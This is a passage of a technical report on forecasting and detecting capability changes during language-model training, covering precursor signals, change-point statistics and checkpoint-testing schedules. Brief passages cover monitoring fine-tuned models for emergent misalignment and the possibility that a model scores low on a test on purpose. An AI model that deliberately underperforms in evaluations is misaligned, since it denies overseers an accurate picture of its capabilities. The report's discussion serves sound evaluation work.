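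### Telling a bifurcation from a steep slope

Closely spaced checkpoints can show how fast a change was, but a smooth change can also fit between two of them. To find out whether there are two stable states, researchers have to vary the training conditions:

| Experiment | Two stable states | One state that changes steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly strengthen a condition, such as the share of relevant data, then weaken it again | The ability appears and disappears at different values, even with much longer training at each value | The two values move together as training at each value gets longer |
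| Train a checkpoint that has the ability and one that lacks it under identical conditions | Their scores stay apart, possibly until noise makes one of them jump | Their scores gradually converge |
| Repeat the experiment with larger networks | The change becomes sharper in the way the theory predicts | The change keeps about the same width |
| Move closer to the threshold from the side where the old state no longer exists | The plateau doubles in length each time the distance falls to a quarter | The plateau follows no such rule |

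Slow training can look like hysteresis, because a network that hasn't finished adjusting still reflects its earlier conditions. In the grokking experiments, some networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalised, so even a long comparison can end too early. Noise can hide real hysteresis by pushing a network out of a stable state before anyone has measured it.

For a language model, the second experiment in the table is probably the most practical. A developer could take checkpoints from before and after a fine-tuning stage that removed an ability, then train both on the same mixture of old and new data. If their scores on that ability converge quickly, restoring some of the old data is enough to repair the loss. If the scores stay apart, the later model may need much more of the old data to regain the ability than the earlier one needs to keep it.

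## Warning signals inside the network

A network's internals can change well before its behaviour does. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained to add, the mechanism for adding by rotation improved for 8,000 steps while accuracy on new questions stayed low. But the researchers knew what to look for only because they had already worked out the finished algorithm. Such a precursor works as a warning only if someone can recognise it in a run whose outcome is still unknown.

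### What a useful warning needs

A warning has to come early enough to act on. Its lead time is

lead time = step at which the capability appears − step at which the alarm goes off

If this is zero or negative, an ordinary test of the capability would have done just as well.

Long lead times are easy to get, though. A rule that raises an alarm at step 100 of every run gives early warning of every event. Researchers need runs in which the capability never appears to expose such a rule. The share of those runs that set off the alarm is the false-alarm rate. Howe produced such runs by removing from the training data whatever the capability depends on or by using an architecture that can't support it.

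The number of these runs matters. If none of n runs sets off a false alarm, the true rate could still (at 95% confidence) be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 9% for 33, which is the total in Howe's experiments with language models.

Researchers also have to define the event in advance. Howe at first counted a capability as present once its score reached half of the run's maximum. A single outlier late in training can shift that maximum and therefore the date of the event, so Howe replaced the rule with fixed thresholds.

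### A forecast for induction heads

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor. Howe tested this precursor on 45 small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each token depended on the one before it, and some sequences repeated at varying distances, so a network couldn't copy by always looking back the same number of tokens.

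Thirty of the networks had two layers and differed only in their random seed. Ten more trained on the same language without any repeats, so learning to copy would not have helped them. The last five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head.

The event was the first time a network's copying advantage reached 2 in two consecutive tests. The advantage is a difference in loss, so a value of 2 means about 7.4 times as much probability on the right token. The event occurred in all 30 networks, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the previous-token score of any first-layer head reached 0.10. This score measures how strongly a head attends to the token just before the current one.

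The 30 alarms went off in almost exactly the same order as the networks learned to copy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to the event, and all lead times were between 825 and 1,125 steps.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, choosing the loss threshold in hindsight to favor it. The loss alarm's rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was 50 steps and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the event, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone and concedes that this was the wrong measure, since the two would have tied. Early improvements in copying itself did not help predict the event in these runs, as their timing had a rank correlation of −0.03 with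 it.

How much does the precursor add to a simple guess? The 30 events spanned only 1,750 steps, so somebody who always guessed step 6,525, the middle of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe used the errors in 15 of the runs to set an interval meant to contain 90% of future events:

event = alarm step + 975, give or take 150

It contained the event in all 15 other runs. The precursor therefore cut the margin of error from 875 steps to 150, though the networks were fairly similar to begin with.

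### Blind tests and a rule of proportion

Howe then published the rule in a public code repository, trained new networks with different settings, and scored the rule once. The first of these blind tests used wider networks and a language with fewer repeats, and all ten events fell inside the interval. The second used a new language, and nine of ten events fell inside the interval. Neither test produced a false alarm, but each included only three runs in which copying was impossible.

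The fixed lead of 975 steps broke down when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm went off at a fairly constant share of the way to the event, with a median of 84.3% and a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the new rule:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

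with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step.

For example, suppose the previous-token score reaches 0.10 at step 5,000. The rule predicts the event near step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800, so the developer has between 550 and 1,800 steps to prepare. The earlier rule, which applies only to networks that learn at the original pace, would give almost the same estimate, 5,975, with a much narrower interval, from 5,825 to 6,125.

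Howe found this proportion by searching runs that had already finished, so it needed its own blind test. In five networks trained at a new learning rate, all five events fell inside the interval. This was a weak test because the interval is about as wide as the whole range seen in the 80 earlier runs. Even if the interval contained only 70% of future events, all five would fall inside it about one time in six. The ratios are better evidence because they lay between 1.160 and 1.226, close to the predicted 1.19.

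Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about five-sixths of the way. Howe suspects that copying competes with other things the network could learn, which would lengthen both periods together, but hasn't tested this. The rule also counts steps from the start of training, so it is unclear what should count as step zero for a capability that appears during fine-tuning, when the weights already contain much of what the model learned earlier.

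### Where the forecasts failed

In the ten runs without repeats, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061, so the alarm didn't go off. This surprised Howe, who had predicted that the heads would form anyway and cause false alarms. They didn't form because, when the next token depends only on the current one, attention to the previous token is useless unless something repeats.

Howe therefore designed a language to make the rule fail. The next token also depended on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful whether or not anything repeated. Ten networks trained on a version of this language in which copying couldn't develop, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

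The fix was to require both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying in the same test. Early copying was also unreliable on its own, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Together, the two signs gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten networks that did learn to copy, they predicted the order of events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination before running the experiment. But choosing it required understanding the mechanism well enough to know what else a previous-token head might be for, and a different language could cause false alarms for a reason nobody has thought of.

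Howe's attempts to forecast grokking, across 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, went worse. On the digits, a forecast that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms. Its lead time collapsed when Howe tried it on runs with altered training, some of which held the overall size of the weights fixed. The forecast used the size of the weights to rule out false alarms, and the altered training broke the link between that size and grokking. A simpler signal, based only on what the network represented, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere.

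Thresholds set on the digits didn't work for modular arithmetic, and vice versa. On modular arithmetic, no rule kept the false-alarm rate to 5%. Some networks built much of the right internal structure but never generalised, and their signals were stronger than those successful networks showed just before the jump.

The most impressive result, a lead of 34,200 steps, turned out to be wrong. It came from Howe's first validation of a signal computed from the spectrum of a network's internal activity, without labelled data. In a confirmation test planned in advance, the signal raised false alarms on new runs that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had altered. Without the second test, it would have looked far better than the precursor of induction.

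### From small networks to public models

Howe also looked for the previous-token head in public checkpoints from three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. The head appeared before copying in all of them. OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 after a billion tokens, when it couldn't copy at all, and could copy by 21 billion. This supports the order of events but gives little information about their timing, because copying could have appeared anywhere in those 20 billion tokens. Five versions of Pythia all learned to copy between the same two checkpoints, so the checkpoints showed no difference in timing to predict.

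The forecasts therefore cover one capability, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Induction is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers already knew which component to watch. Nobody has identified an equivalent component for most capabilities that worry developers, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks. A large developer would also struggle to do the comparison runs. Howe could train dozens of networks on a single graphics card, but a company usually trains its largest model once. It could train smaller models without the relevant data, though the false-alarm rate measured on those might not hold for the large one.

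### Signals that don't need a known mechanism

A more general signal would react to any important change in a network, even one that nobody had anticipated. The best-developed candidate is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how many ways there are to change the weights without making the loss worse. It is the same λ that Carroll and colleagues used as a measure of complexity when they explained why in-context learning fades. Consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the current loss. As ε shrinks, so does this region, and apart from a slowly changing factor,

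volume of the region ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If its loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Cutting ε to a hundredth shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. A network with a low λ is therefore simpler in the sense that many changes to its weights make no difference. In a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

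Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off, then checked what the model had learned in each:

| Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
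| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |

The match is good, and the method found the stages without any information about induction heads. The researchers found no notable change in a fifth stage. But they analysed a finished run, smoothing the whole curve before looking for level stretches, and a level stretch is recognisable only after it ends. They report no lead times or false alarms. λ also doesn't indicate which ability is changing, so finding that out still requires testing.

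There may be an earlier precursor than Howe's. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would later carry out induction began passing information to each other in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's output had measurably changed. They could identify these heads because they knew which ones ended up doing the copying. No one has tested whether the heads can be identified in advance.

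Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose a spectral signal modelled on heat capacity, which in physics can peak at a phase transition. According to Howe, it showed early signs of change in four kinds of transition, but the pair didn't report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare it with simpler signals. Howe's own spectral signal looked excellent until it was tested that way, so it is too early to treat Hennick and Corlouer's as a forecast.

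In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied a signal that exists only in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends every token to a few of them. The researchers took ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, and recorded the sequence of experts that each training text passed through. They compared texts by counting how many changes would turn one text's sequence into another's. After the model had learned a group of texts, their sequences became more alike, even though the loss on those texts had stopped falling.

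The similarity of the routes closely tracked accuracy on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Correlations between the difference in routes and accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss was a poor guide. However, the calculation left out all checkpoints before accuracy began its steady rise, so it shows that routing tracks an improvement already under way, not that it gives early warning of one. It also relies on very few points, probably four to six per subject judging by the exact values of the rank correlations, and any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over so few checkpoints. The signal could still save money because it needs no test questions.

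### Forecasts made before the run

Some forecasts don't require watching the run at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes and context sizes, meaning the number of texts in each step and the number of tokens in each text. The point at which induction heads began to form followed a simple formula:

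tokens until induction heads ≈ 574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context size)^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each per step, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. Varying the number of weights from 50 million to 7 billion made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

That correlation covers settings that differ by several orders of magnitude, so a single forecast can still be inaccurate. Pythia trains on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula predicts induction at about 0.8 billion tokens. In Howe's measurements, Pythia-70M acquired it later, between 1.07 and 2.1 billion. The formula also gives the same answer for every seed, whereas a precursor can distinguish runs that differ only in their seed. A developer could use the formula to decide when to start looking and the precursor to narrow down the time.

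Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. In artificial data, this depended on how often a token reappeared within a text and how reliably the same token followed it again. Their fitted boundary is

reliability needed = 0.156 × (share of tokens that repeat an earlier one)^−0.378

If half of all tokens are repeats, a repeated token must be followed by the same token as before about 20% of the time. If only 1% are repeats, the required rate rises to about 89%. This method can forecast a negative result, which most of the others can't.

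Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict which abilities larger models will have. They model accuracy on a task as flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Fine-tuning a model on the task makes the rise begin earlier, in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights on varying amounts of data D and fitted the curve

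E = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, to estimate the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the predictions for models with 7 and 13 billion weights were all within 0.1 of the true loss. The method worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on a broad set of exam questions and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense.

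An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming benchmark that the Llama 2 models almost completely failed, they predicted that success would begin at a loss 0.15 lower than that of the largest model. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, compared with 70 billion for the existing model. No Llama 2 model of that size exists to check the prediction. Larger models were also already known to succeed on the four benchmarks, so the study can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also requires training data for the ability, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought to test.

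### Can any of these signals warn of a loss?

None of the forecasts above predicts the loss of a capability. Howe noticed that Pythia-70M's induction score fell late in training but didn't test whether any earlier signal predicted the fall. The previous-token head might be worth watching here too, because in Singh and colleagues' image experiments, first-layer heads stopped attending to the preceding item as in-context learning faded. Nobody has measured whether such a change comes early enough to serve as a warning.

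The general signals also don't distinguish losing an ability from gaining one. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer linear rules from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and λ fell. But λ also fell in their language model while previous-token heads were forming, a step towards a new ability. Correlation traps, the signal from the anti-grokking experiments, have a similar weakness, since they also appeared in a network that lost almost no accuracy.

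*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a signal based on a theory of bifurcations. The researchers tested it on an image model by changing the training conditions partway through. When they switched to very small batches, the signal differed visibly after 25 batches from that of an undisturbed run, while the training loss looked normal. But the model then got better at grouping images. The researchers used one seed per condition and chose the thresholds afterwards, so even the lead time is provisional.

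Sudden spikes in the training loss are one kind of deterioration that researchers have forecast with a measured false-alarm rate. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, studied spikes in transformers learning modular addition. They tried to predict each one up to 500 steps ahead from the recent history of the loss. Their new measure estimates how many independent quantities one would need to describe that history, and it caught 22 of 23 spikes. A much simpler measure caught all 23:

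roughness = typical change from one step to the next / typical variation over the whole window

Low roughness triggered the warning. It means the loss is drifting instead of jittering around a constant value. Both rules gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps, or about one every 4,100 steps. That rate is tolerable if each alarm only saves an extra checkpoint, but not if it stops the run. A spike in the overall loss is also easier to notice than the disappearance of one ability among many.

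Fine-tuning a model on narrow but harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored models for this loss of good behaviour. They first found seven directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty and harmlessness. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs used these seven measurements to predict the share of harmful answers, and an alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%.

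This monitor missed 4 of 217 harmful checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. But in the 24 runs that turned harmful, the alarm came before the behaviour changed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full test. Its thresholds also transferred poorly to a larger model. When fitted to models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the monitor missed every harmful checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion. It still missed 16% after the researchers refitted it to that model.

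The obvious internal signals have failed as warnings of ordinary forgetting during fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved. None of these differed noticeably between the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that didn't. The two-weight network from the section on forgetting shows why distance can mislead. Moving both weights from 0 to 1 doesn't harm the old task, but moving only one ruins it, even though the total distance is shorter.

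Forgetting after a switch to new data also leaves little time for a warning. The image classifiers that De Lange and colleagues trained on pairs of digits lost 86 percentage points within ten updates. A forecast would have to come before the switch, and the most direct way to get one is to try the new data on a copy of the model. *TuneAhead* (2026) does this with a short trial run and measures

early forgetting = score on an unrelated task before the trial − score after it

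It reports that this early drop predicts later damage surprisingly well. The trial detects a loss that has already begun, but in a copy that the developer can throw away. It covers only the abilities that the developer chooses to test.

A trial can also help identify which examples a model will forget. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), researchers first trained image classifiers for five epochs with most of their weights frozen. The loss on each image after this stage correlated at 0.30 to 0.45 with how quickly the classifier later forgot the image. The correlation was almost as high when the early loss came from a run with a different seed, so the correlation partly reflects how hard the images are. A correlation this weak can help a developer choose which examples to replay, but it can't show whether the classifier will forget a particular one.

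## What tests at checkpoints can catch

Most capabilities have no known precursor, so developers mainly rely on testing what a model can do at saved checkpoints. They can use simple arithmetic to work out how long a change can go unnoticed and how small a change the tests can detect.

### Delays and missed dips

Suppose a developer tests a model every D steps, and a lasting change is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests. Then

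average delay before a test detects the change = D / 2

longest delay = D

With a test every 1,000 steps, a new capability goes unnoticed for 500 steps on average and 1,000 at most.

If training continues during a test, the test's length adds to the delay in detecting a change in capability. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, automated benchmarks take days, and closer assessments of dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If a developer spends two weeks assessing each daily checkpoint, the result arrives an average of 14.5 days after the capability changes. Testing two checkpoints a day would reduce this only to 14.25 days. Using a faster test or pausing training during the test would help far more than testing checkpoints more often.

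Temporary changes are harder to catch. If a change lasts d steps, and d is shorter than D,

chance that a test falls within it = d / D

Tests every 1,000 steps have a 10% chance of catching a 100-step dip, and tests every 10,000 steps have a 1% chance. For a 90% chance, the tests would have to be about 111 steps apart. If a run contains five unrelated dips of this length, tests every 1,000 steps have a 41% chance of catching at least one.

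These formulas assume that the timing of the change is unrelated to the timing of the tests. The stability gap breaks this assumption, because the drop comes just after a switch to new data, while developers often test at the end of a training stage.

When the likely time of a dip is known, a few well-timed tests can catch it. A developer could run ten tests after each switch, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. If a dip in that period starts at one step and lasts until twice that step, such as from step 20 to step 40, at least one test will fall within it. Tests at steps 32 and 64 would have caught the early collapse in recall of old facts in Palit and colleagues' transformer, but tests every 1,000 steps would have found only the slow decline that followed.

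### Noise and false alarms

A test also has to distinguish a real change from luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and each of two checkpoints answers n questions, the typical chance difference between their scores is

standard error of the difference = √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, this is 7.1 percentage points. About 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 14 points, so a smaller difference between two checkpoints is within the range of chance. The range shrinks slowly as the test gets longer:

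| Questions per test | Differences within chance, at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | up to 14 points |
| 400 | up to 7 points |
| 1,000 | up to 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | up to 1.4 points |

A true fall of 14 points on a 100-question test would cross this line only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. The true fall has to be about 20 points for an 80% chance of detection.

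Using the same questions at both checkpoints makes smaller changes detectable, because most answers usually stay the same. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √(share of answers that changed / n), where n is the number of questions. If 20 of 100 answers change, a difference of about 9 points can be distinguished from noise, compared with 14 points if each checkpoint gets different questions.

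Testing many capabilities creates a different problem. Suppose a developer tracks 50 capabilities over 100 checkpoints and raises an alarm whenever a score differs from the previous one by more than chance would produce 95% of the time. Even if nothing real happens,

expected false alarms = 50 × 100 × 0.05 = 250

Some of these will look especially convincing, because one unluckily low score can make a capability seem to vanish at one checkpoint and return at the next.

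A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but also hides real changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the run below 5%, the developer would have to ignore differences of up to 4.4 standard errors, which is 31 points on a 100-question test. Lowering the threshold back to 14 points without raising that chance would take about 500 questions per test.

It takes less work to repeat only the comparisons that raised an alarm, with new questions at both checkpoints. If the second comparison must show a change in the same direction, only about 6 of the 250 false alarms remain. The developer can do this only if it kept both checkpoints.

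### Adding up small changes

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is a poor way to detect a small but lasting change, since each comparison ignores all earlier scores. Change-point methods use the whole series. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. To watch for a fall, the developer updates a running total after each test:

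new total = old total + usual score − latest score − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up in the total. Suppose a model usually scores 70% on 100 questions, the allowance is 3.5 points and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 20. While true accuracy stays at 70%, each test lowers the total by 3.5 points on average, so the total stays near zero. If true accuracy falls to 63%, each test adds 3.5 points on average and the alarm goes off after about six tests. A direct comparison of two checkpoints would usually miss a fall of 7 points.

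If the noise is independent from test to test, a standard approximation gives this rule about one false alarm in 4,000 tests. That is one or two false alarms over the 5,000 tests in the example above, instead of 250. But six tests at intervals of 1,000 steps take about 6,000 steps, and a small dip would be over by then. A very large fall, such as 30 points, would usually set off the alarm at once.

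The rule also requires an expected score to compare each result with. Most scores rise during training, so the developer has to predict how each one will rise, and can mistake an error in that prediction for a change in the model.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used a version of CUSUM that looks back over a finished run. They trained a language model with the design of Meta's OPT on 100 million words and saved checkpoints up to step 30,800, more often at the start. The test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule of English grammar. It covers 67 kinds of contrast with 1,000 pairs each. At every checkpoint, the researchers measured the gap between how surprising the model found the correct sentences and how surprising it found the incorrect ones. Then, for each checkpoint t, they calculated

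CUSUM at t = | average gap after t − average gap up to t |

and dated the change to the checkpoint with the highest value. They also used a software library called ruptures. It divides the series into segments so that the values within each segment are as alike as possible, and it can report that nothing changed. The table gives the average date of the change, in training steps, by each method:

| Course of learning | Kinds of contrast | CUSUM | Ruptures |
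|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred correct sentences early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Preferred correct sentences only late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Preferred incorrect sentences early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods place the change in the second group more than 13,000 steps apart. One contrast in the first group concerns verbs such as "break" that can mean causing an event. For that contrast, CUSUM places the change at step 30,000 and ruptures places it at step 8,200.

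The CUSUM formula probably explains much of this. If the gap grows in a straight line, the averages before and after a split differ by the same amount wherever the series is split, so noise determines which checkpoint has the highest value. The noise is greatest near the ends, where one of the averages includes only a few checkpoints. Many of the CUSUM dates fall near an end of the run, at step 350 or 1,250 or after step 28,000, even though the researchers left out the outermost checkpoints. The usual form of the statistic gives less weight to the ends by multiplying each difference by √(t × (T − t) / T), where t is the number of checkpoints before the split and T is the total number. The formula also produces a date even if nothing has changed.

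Manna and colleagues found no contrast on which the model was right early and wrong late. They compared averages over the first and last 30% of checkpoints, so they would have missed a preference that the model lost and regained in between. But in 24 of the 67 cases, the model settled early on the wrong preference and kept it, so the timing of a change doesn't show whether the model learned the right thing.

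### Dating a change in the Pythia checkpoints

The public Pythia checkpoints are an example of how a saving schedule limits what researchers can find out. The 154 checkpoints consist of the initial weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

Howe found that induction appeared in Pythia between two measurements, at 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Each training step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so these measurements correspond to steps 512 and 1,000. Between them, the copying advantage rose from 0.022 to 9.7, or in terms of probability, from a factor of 1.02 to a factor of about 16,000.

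The change therefore took at most 488 steps, or 0.34% of the run. The best single estimate of when it happened is the midpoint, step 756, which could be off by up to 244 steps. These checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether copying appeared in a single step or improved steadily over all 488. If the developers had saved only every 10,000 steps, induction would have been present in every checkpoint after the initial weights. A test of the mechanism would have helped, because the previous-token score, which measures a precursor of induction, had already reached 0.37 at step 512.

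Testing all 154 checkpoints for every capability is often unnecessary. Bisection, the method that Baherwani and colleagues used, works like looking up a word in a dictionary:

1. Test the final checkpoint. If it fails, the search ends without a date.
2. If it passes, test the checkpoint in the middle of the series.
3. If the middle one passes, the capability appeared earlier, so search the first half. If it fails, search the second half.
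4. Repeat until only two neighbouring checkpoints remain, one that fails and one that passes.

Each test halves the number of candidates, so eight tests are enough for up to 256 checkpoints.

The method works only if the model never loses the capability after gaining it. Suppose a model can copy from step 1,000 to step 20,000, then loses the ability and regains it at step 100,000. The final checkpoint passes and the middle one fails, so the search moves to the second half of the run and dates the capability to step 100,000. It misses both the first gain and the loss. If the model had not regained the ability, the final checkpoint would have failed, the search would have ended after that one test, and the researchers would have concluded that the model never had it.

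Pythia-70M's induction score falls late in training, so this can matter in practice. If a researcher required a score of 0.5, a search that tested the checkpoint at step 32,000 would find a low score and place the arrival of induction after that step.

Noise can also send the search into the wrong half. If each of eight tests has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the chance of at least one error is 34%. It is safer to test about ten evenly spaced checkpoints first, then bisect only between two neighbours with clearly different results.

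Saving checkpoints more often than they are tested lets developers use bisection to find when a change occurred. For example, a developer could save a checkpoint every 100 steps but test only every 10,000. When a test reveals a lasting change, seven more tests can locate it to within 100 steps, which can identify the training data and settings in use at the time. The developer still doesn't notice the change any sooner, and a dip that ends before the next test still goes unnoticed.

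### What a score of zero means

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same formula that gave the upper limit on false-alarm rates for Howe's forecasts. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model fails all 1,000 attempts, the upper limit drops to 0.3%.

More attempts don't help if the test fails to bring out a capability the model has. Zheng and colleagues' model scored about 10% on old questions whose answers it still stored, and a thousand more questions would only have measured that score more precisely.

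The problem is worse in the middle of training. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that testers might learn little from a benchmark run on an early-stage model before fine-tuning. Testers can partly address this by putting worked examples in the prompt, letting the model reason step by step, giving it tools and allowing many attempts. If the model still fails, they know only that the prompts they tried didn't work.

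Testers can also run a short fine-tuning test. As in the relearning experiments, they train a copy of the checkpoint and a model that never had the capability on some examples of the task, then test both on others. If both improve, there is still a risk that people who are later able to fine-tune the tested model could teach it the task too. If neither improves, that is better evidence that the capability is absent than failing the task without fine-tuning, but only for this amount and kind of training.

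The most careful company policies include tests of this sort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to use versions of a model without the safety training that could hide dangerous skills, and to do at least basic fine-tuning so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. OpenAI's policy treats the result of any single round of such tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

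A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers investigate unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones. This practice also helps detect forgetting, because a sudden fall in a score would prompt further tests.

### What different schedules cost

A thorough test at every checkpoint would be ideal but takes too much work. The table compares three schedules for a run of 100,000 steps, with made-up costs of 1 unit for a quick automated test and 100 units for a thorough one with fine-tuning and expert review. The third schedule assumes that five quick tests raise an alarm:

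| Schedule | Total cost | Average delay for a lasting change | Chance of catching a 100-step dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test every 10,000 steps | 1,000 | 5,000 steps | 1% |
| Thorough test every 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 500 steps | 10% |
| Quick test every 1,000 steps, thorough test after each alarm and every 50,000 steps | 800 | 500 steps if the quick test reacts, otherwise 25,000 | 10% if the quick test reacts, otherwise 0.2% |

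The triggered schedule uses the fewest units and can catch a change as quickly as the densest schedule, but only if the quick test can detect that change. A capability that appears only with a special prompt would go unnoticed until a thorough test. The total also depends on the number of false alarms. With 250 of them, the triggered schedule would use 25,300 units, far more than thorough tests every 1,000 steps.

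Besides using a score as the trigger, the developer could run a thorough test when a precursor appears or after a change in the training data or learning rate.

Quick tests need little compute. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. A test with 1,000 questions and 1,000 tokens per question uses a million tokens, so for a Pythia model it takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as one training step. Running it every 100 steps would add less than 0.2% to the run. The real figure is higher, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently, and long tasks with tools need many more tokens. Still, false alarms and experts' time are likely to limit how often tests are run before compute does.

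### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. One part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign must run tests lighter than a full risk assessment throughout a model's life (Measure 1.2), and must describe and justify the "trigger points" for these tests (Measure 1.1). They can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other criteria. At a minimum, they must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

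The Code doesn't fix an interval, so D could be 1% of a training run or all of it. This flexibility is useful because a suitable interval depends on the run, and a developer might reasonably test more often after changing the training data. When justifying its trigger points, as the Code requires, a developer could use the arithmetic above to state how long a lasting change might go unnoticed and how large it would have to be for the test to detect it, though the Code doesn't require either number.

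The lighter tests also don't have to meet the standards in the Code's Appendix 3, which include state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. Because they run during training, these tests have the best chance of catching a change early, but the lower standards also make them the most likely to miss a hidden capability. If their results are worrying, the developer must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment. Like other triggered schedules, this one depends on the quick test detecting the change.

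### Anthropic's change of approach

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tied thorough assessments to growth in capability. One became due when either of two things had happened since the last assessment:

- A model had improved on automated tests in risky fields by at least as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would produce. This measure converts better performance, whether from more computation or better methods, into an equivalent amount of training compute.
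- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capabilities had accumulated.

The company aimed to finish the assessment, and decide what to do, within about a month.

A large part of a training run can pass before effective compute grows fourfold and the next assessment is due. If effective compute grows in proportion to training steps and one assessment takes place a quarter of the way through, the next is due at the end. A capability that appeared at a random point between the two would go unassessed for 37.5% of the run on average, and the assessment itself could take another month. Anthropic could shorten the interval, since its policy allowed the responsible official to limit further training if a model was only just below a danger threshold.

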